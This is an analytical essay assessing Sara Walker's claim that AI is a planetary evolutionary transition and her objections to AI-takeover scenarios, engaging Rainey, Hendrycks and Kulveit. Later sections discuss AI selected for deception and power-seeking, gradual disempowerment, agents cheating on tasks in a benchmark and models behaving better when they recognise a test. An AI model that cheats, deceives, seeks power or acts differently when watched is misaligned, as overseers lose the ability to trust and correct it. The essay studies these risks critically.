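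Judged this way, neither of the essay's examples shows that the transition has happened. Monitoring the planet helps only if someone responds to the data, as Walker herself says. Training a language model on the world's text gathers a lot of information but doesn't make anyone use it to look after the planet. A civilisation might reach the fourth stage mostly through good treaties and ordinary computers. AI could speed up the transition or add to the uncontrolled effects that define the third stage.

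It is also unclear what selection could mean for an entire planet, since planets don't have offspring. The Gaia hypothesis, proposed by James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis, holds that life helps keep Earth habitable through feedback, and critics similarly objected that natural selection could not produce such a system. Frank and colleagues acknowledge the objection and point to later work on mechanisms that might favour stabilising feedback. In her essay, Walker concedes that biological modes of evolution don't apply to whole biospheres and that nobody fully understands what evolution does at that scale. I think this is the weakest part of her case, because she asks readers to see AI as the next step in a process she can't yet describe.

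Gardels, Noema's editor-in-chief, was more impressed. In *From Biosphere To Technosphere*, he compares Walker's account with that of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who imagined communication technology joining human minds into a "noosphere", or sphere of reason. Gardels takes the resemblance as a sign that she has identified something important. The resemblance is weak evidence, because the two accounts aren't independent. Frank and colleagues discuss Teilhard's noosphere and build on a less theological version of the idea by the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky.

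### Whether AI is a major evolutionary transition

Evolutionary biologists have a stricter test for transitions that produce a new kind of individual. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, selection has to start acting mainly on the larger unit, and its parts have to lose the ability to reproduce independently, so more cooperation or complexity isn't enough. A standard example is the complex cell, which began as a partnership between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, whose descendants can no longer live apart.

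Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, consider whether people and AI could combine in a similar way. They imagine a worldwide AI system that doesn't reproduce but works as a unit, advising people and mediating between them until it is part of the structure of society. A summary from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), lists signs they think are already visible. AI systems influence which partners people meet and which jobs they get, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. Rainey and Hochberg still regard the idea as speculative.

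Paul Rainey has since argued in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) that, for this to change, the combination of human and AI must itself reproduce and pass on its traits. He considers today's language models to fall short of this. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, so the models change over time and may alter how humans evolve, but they don't reproduce independently.

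He describes two ways the test could be met. AI systems might start reproducing and evolving as their own lineages, and then enter a partnership with humans, as the two microbes did. Or parents might pass AI on to their children. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already suggested that this could work by copying algorithms from the parents' devices to devices assigned to their offspring. If families with some human–AI combinations then had more children than others, selection could act on the combination. This does not require the AI to be an agent, so the transition could happen even if Jaeger is right about mimicry.

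Businesses offer a third and perhaps more plausible example. Companies compete, but they don't normally have offspring that inherit their ways of working. Rainey suggests that AI could change this if a company's routines and knowledge became software that someone could copy into a new company. The new firm would resemble its parent even with different staff. Competition might then favour the combinations of staff and software that copied themselves most reliably, and firms might keep the staff who complied best with the software.

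AI is therefore not yet a major transition by Rainey's standard. Walker can reasonably reply that she was using a different one. She cites the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, who linked each major transition to new ways of storing and transferring information. Language qualifies on that basis, although no human society has become a single reproducing organism. Rainey counts language among the innovations that reshaped human evolution without creating a new individual.

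Walker's second claim is most defensible if it means that AI may turn out to be a transition of the same kind as language. She told Bailey that people can now access language and social information "in a dynamic way from a hard drive". This changes how a society uses what it knows, and it could have enormous consequences. But it wouldn't show that humanity and its computers are becoming one living thing, and Walker goes beyond the evidence when she writes that planetary life is emerging with a new "brain-like functionality".

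Szathmáry has also addressed the question, with more alarm. In April 2026, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he and his colleagues warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They review early steps in that direction, including agents that deploy themselves, and in *Evolvable AI* they describe the result as a possible "Life 2.0". They want controls on replication, and selection pressures that work against deception and loss of control. They think the transition depends on AI beginning to evolve, and that societies can still influence it.

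Walker presents the transition as something one might expect as societies grow more complex. Hochberg likewise says that it would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", though he adds that many past transitions involved a loss of autonomy. In the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the position of the mitochondria, and that AI's origin within the human lineage "would confer no protection". Biology already has examples of a lineage producing something that harms it, such as the contagious facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, which are descended from devils' own cells.

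## Her objections to the usual pictures of AGI and AI takeover

Walker spends only a few lines of her essay on the danger that Rainey warns about. She calls a world in which machines replace biological life "the stuff of nightmares", then says that this fear leaves out the part technology may play in the evolution of living planets. She went much further on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024, where she described the usual story as one about a "super machine in a box" that is smart and kills everybody, and called it bad science fiction. She thinks it misdescribes both the technology and the people who use it. She gave her reasons in conversation, so they are less developed than the arguments in the essay, and some could be right even if others are wrong.

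### Language models as a crystal of human language

Walker told Fridman that a language model is "a crystallization of human language in a computer". For most of its history, language was active only across many human brains, though people could store pieces of it in writing. A book preserves sentences but can't reply to a reader. A language model also stores some of how people use language, so people can converse with it. She compares this with the evolution of genomes. The first genes were probably messy and held little information, while complex cells have an elaborate genetic system that they can read and rewrite.

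She also thinks people find each new way of storing language traumatic. Writing disturbed them because the dead seemed to speak, and books disturbed them because so many copies might dilute the information.

Fridman objected that a crystal sounds limited in its abilities. Walker replied that she chose the word on purpose, because each model is a crystal of the language as it stood when the model was trained, while people go on making new models. So her claim is mainly about where a model's knowledge comes from. When she added that people had put "collective intelligence in a box", Fridman asked how much smarter the collective was than one person. She objected to the question and gave no estimate.

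The description has become less complete since then. Developers now also train models by having them attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, so models learn partly from their own trial and error. Models have also produced mathematical proofs that were not in any human text.

Walker could fairly answer that the definitions and many of the methods in such proofs were already in the human record, and that human mathematicians also build on what they inherit. But then we learn little about what people can get out of a model from calling it a crystal.

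If a model is mainly a crystal of what people had already written, it should do worse on problems whose central idea is missing from its training. But failing such a problem wouldn't prove that this is the cause, because problems also differ in how easily a model can check its work. With a proof checker, a model can find out whether each attempted proof is valid. Inventing a better way to train AI takes slow, expensive experiments, and someone has to judge which results matter. Models may be weaker at that kind of work for reasons unrelated to where their knowledge came from.

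### Whether AGI would be a level above people

Walker's dislike of the word "smarter" owes a lot to the physicist David Deutsch. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. The idea is related to universal computation, in which any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way, so another mind could be faster than ours or remember more, but we could eventually understand anything it did.

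Walker told Fridman that no individual understands everything but that humans have this general capability. An AGI would have it too, so it would be on the same level. A computer might be far better than a person at factoring numbers into primes without being able to understand a wider range of things. She suggests that AI may be enhancing particular human abilities, as telescopes and microscopes enhanced eyesight.

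Deutsch's argument about explanation is much less secure than his argument about computers. Mathematicians can define a universal computer exactly and prove that a given machine is one, but nobody has a comparable definition of an explanation, or a proof that human brains can produce every explanation.

Even if Deutsch is right, a takeover doesn't require a higher kind of mind. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model that is exactly as capable as one good engineer but works ten times as fast. If the work divides neatly, the copies do 100,000 engineer-days of work in a day, which would take one engineer 400 years at 250 working days a year. A human reviewer might be able to understand any line of the resulting code but couldn't read all of it. The copies could also coordinate more closely than 10,000 people, since they have the same training and can exchange their work almost instantly.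 Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the argument doesn't depend on the model understanding anything the engineer can't.

Deutsch answers the point about speed by saying that people can use the same hardware to extend their own thinking. Walker's comparison with telescopes suggests something similar. But an astronomer decides what to do about what a telescope shows, while companies now use AI agents that take actions themselves. The extra speed adds to people's own abilities only as long as they can direct it, and people who fear a takeover worry that they won't be able to.

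She told Bailey in 2025 that even "supposedly superintelligent machines" can't know everything, because of principles established in the last century. She probably means the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on what nobody can prove or compute. On The Jim Rutt Show, she also complained that people who use AI for science often confuse fitting the data with understanding it. Her example is Ptolemy's astronomy, in which planets move on circles upon circles. Versions of it once gave better predictions than newer models that came closer to explaining the planets' motion.

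Both points are reasonable criticisms of the way people talk about AI, but they do little to rule out an AI takeover. A system doesn't have to know everything to defeat an opponent. If it could predict how voters or investors would behave, it might gain a great deal of power over them without meeting Walker's standard for understanding.

She treats consciousness as a separate matter. In *Information, Aliens, and the Origin of Life*, a 2018 episode of the Big Biology podcast, she said that people often confuse it with intelligence and that it may require the right physical material. She said complex chemical systems might become conscious before silicon chips do. She told Fridman that some people are probably already convinced that AI systems are conscious, and that nobody can settle the question without a testable theory. A takeover doesn't depend on the answer, since an agent can break into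 a computer or mislead its user whether or not it is conscious.

### One system or a rival species

Walker told Fridman that she gets "really upset" when people talk about AI as a species. Her alternative is the technosphere, in which people and technology form one system. She thinks people are good at seeing others as outsiders and bad at noticing when they are part of the same thing. For example, she regards the argument between camps in American politics as the way a society solves its problems, though it looks like a fight to those taking part. In her view, AI also operates at the level of societies, and people are adding to their own abilities as they build it. She points out that the biosphere didn't eliminate its whole history each time it produced a new species.

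That is true of the biosphere, but most species that have ever lived are extinct. Walker made a similar point in 2018, when she told Big Biology that no species has lasted for the planet's entire history. She added that she had no qualms about humanity's descendants being AI, because people had created it and it would still be part of our lineage.

This remark shows that she and people who fear a takeover are addressing different concerns. If AI systems replaced humanity, the lineage that began with the first cells would continue, and by that measure nothing would have gone wrong. Most people who fear a takeover are thinking about their children, or about everyone now alive, and a surviving lineage is little comfort to them. In the same interview, Walker also said it was critically important to make AI good for humanity, and she praised the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works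 on risks from AI. But that concern doesn't come from her account of life.

Other researchers have been developing a similar alternative. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*, a working group met there in September 2026 to look for a way of thinking about AI as neither a master nor a servant. It considered symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms combine into a new form of life. James Evans, a University of Chicago professor who helped organise the meeting, says that on this view AI "in some sense becomes part of us". The group plans a position paper and thinks its work could lead people to rethink AI safety. Google partly funded the meeting and employs two of its four organisers.

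Symbiosis describes how closely two things depend on each other, but not which of them has more control, as Rainey's comparison with mitochondria showed. People could be deeply integrated with AI and still have little control over what the combined system does.

### Whether a takeover needs bad people

Walker told Fridman that people still maintain much of the balance between humans and technology. She said a shift of power to the technology would require "some very bad human actors", which she called a real risk. She began to mention another possibility but broke off and said she didn't know how that would happen unless people were trying to bring it about.

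Two well-known papers describe dynamics of this kind, though neither is a reply to her. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* the year before (2023). He argues that evolution needs only variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread, and that AI development has all three. Developers make many systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Companies and armies also compete, so those that let AI make more decisions with less supervision may beat more cautious ones. The systems that spread will be those good at getting adopted and staying in use, and Hendrycks expects these to include systems that deceive people and seek power. He based this forecast on general principles soon after ChatGPT's release, when there was little evidence about how AI agents behaved.

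Walker can't easily reject the premise, because she counts human choice as a form of selection. She could say that competition selects companies made up of people and software together, so a gain for the software needn't be a loss for the people. She could also point out that selection by humans often produces helpful creatures, such as the dogs that breeders made from wolves. But breeders who wanted flat faces also produced pugs that struggle to breathe. Customers who choose agents by how much work they finish may likewise get agents that hide how they finished it.

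*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without an AI rebellion or a villain. It argues that institutions serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, but also because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, institutions will need people less and have less reason to take notice of them.

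A manager can replace a department with software to keep prices down, and a competitor can do the same a month later, without either meaning harm. But if most companies do it, wages will buy a smaller share of what the economy produces, and taxes on AI companies will fund more of the government's work. The government will then have more reason to listen to those companies, which can use their influence to shape laws and the news people see, making the change harder to reverse. By then, people could still have the vote but find that it changes little.

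This is close to Walker's own picture of individuals as parts of a larger system that none of them controls. In the Big Biology interview, one speaker says that people worry about when AI will take over, but that it already has, because technology dominates so much of their lives. The transcript credits the line to one of the hosts, but from the context it is probably Walker's. The speaker considers this different but not bad.

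Walker's best reply is that people make each of these decisions and could make different ones. She told Bailey she hopes people will "make good choices about what future they want". Kulveit and colleagues also think people can prevent the outcome, and propose ways to do it. But Walker seems to expect the system to stay in balance unless someone tries to upset it. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to lose that balance unless people make a special effort, because any company that holds back may lose business to one that doesn't. Walker could add that AI still depends on people to build its chips and power stations. That is true today, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns what happens as this dependence shrinks.

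There is also evidence that AI agents misbehave without a bad person directing them. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests of how often agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If real work resembled the tests, an agent with the lowest rate would still cheat 8,000 times in a million runs.

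Such cases count against the idea that harmful conduct always needs a human who wants it, but they are weak evidence about a takeover. An agent that cheats may only be finding an easier way to finish its task. To take power from people and keep it, AI systems would have to pursue an aim across many tasks and resist correction, and gaming a test doesn't demonstrate either ability. Good behaviour in a test doesn't prove a model is safe either, since it may behave better when it recognises the test. Walker could fairly add that developers decide how to train and supervise these agents, so people still have a good deal of influence over what the agents do.

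### Fear as an immune response

Walker explained the popularity of the takeover story to Fridman by saying that doomsday talk is partly society's "immune response" to knowing that serious problems are coming. She thinks people frighten themselves more than they need to and so try to act more quickly, which she considers good.

This may be right about the effect of such talk, but it can't show that the fear is exaggerated, which would require examining the threat itself. Immune systems react to both dangerous infections and harmless pollen, and a doctor can't tell from the strength of the reaction which one is present.

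She added that people may not understand the ways in which AI is existentially threatening for "another century or two, if ever", but she was certain that they are not the ways people describe now. It is hard to see how she could know this, because if a proper understanding is a century away, it is too early to rule out any of today's descriptions, including the one she calls bad science fiction. A more modest version of her point is plausible. People who lived through the arrival of printing could not have foreseen most of its effects on religion and politics, and people today are probably missing something just as large.

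Her emphasis has changed since 2018, when she told Big Biology that she was interested in the AI control problem, which is how to keep advanced systems under human control. She didn't yet know how to approach it from her own research, but hoped to have more to say in a couple of years. She already expected "some kind of hybrid system" of people and machines. By 2024 she was rejecting the usual description of the problem, and in 2025 she talked to Bailey mostly about choice and an open future. She has kept the idea of a hybrid system throughout, but in these interviews she never returns to how people would control it.

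She does fear more immediate dangers. She told Fridman that she finds deepfakes terrifying, along with the use of AI to control weapons, to make child sexual abuse material, or to convince someone that a relative has been kidnapped or killed. She wants "all kinds of new legislation" and guardrails to stop people from abusing the technology, though she didn't propose any particular law.

Nearly all of these dangers involve a person doing something wrong, which fits her view of where the risk lies. The exception is the pace of change. Walker said she couldn't see how power would shift to machines without people pushing it that way. Fridman suggested that the speed of development might be enough, and she agreed that the "rapid rate is scary". She didn't say how to slow it down, and rules against abuse would do little to help.
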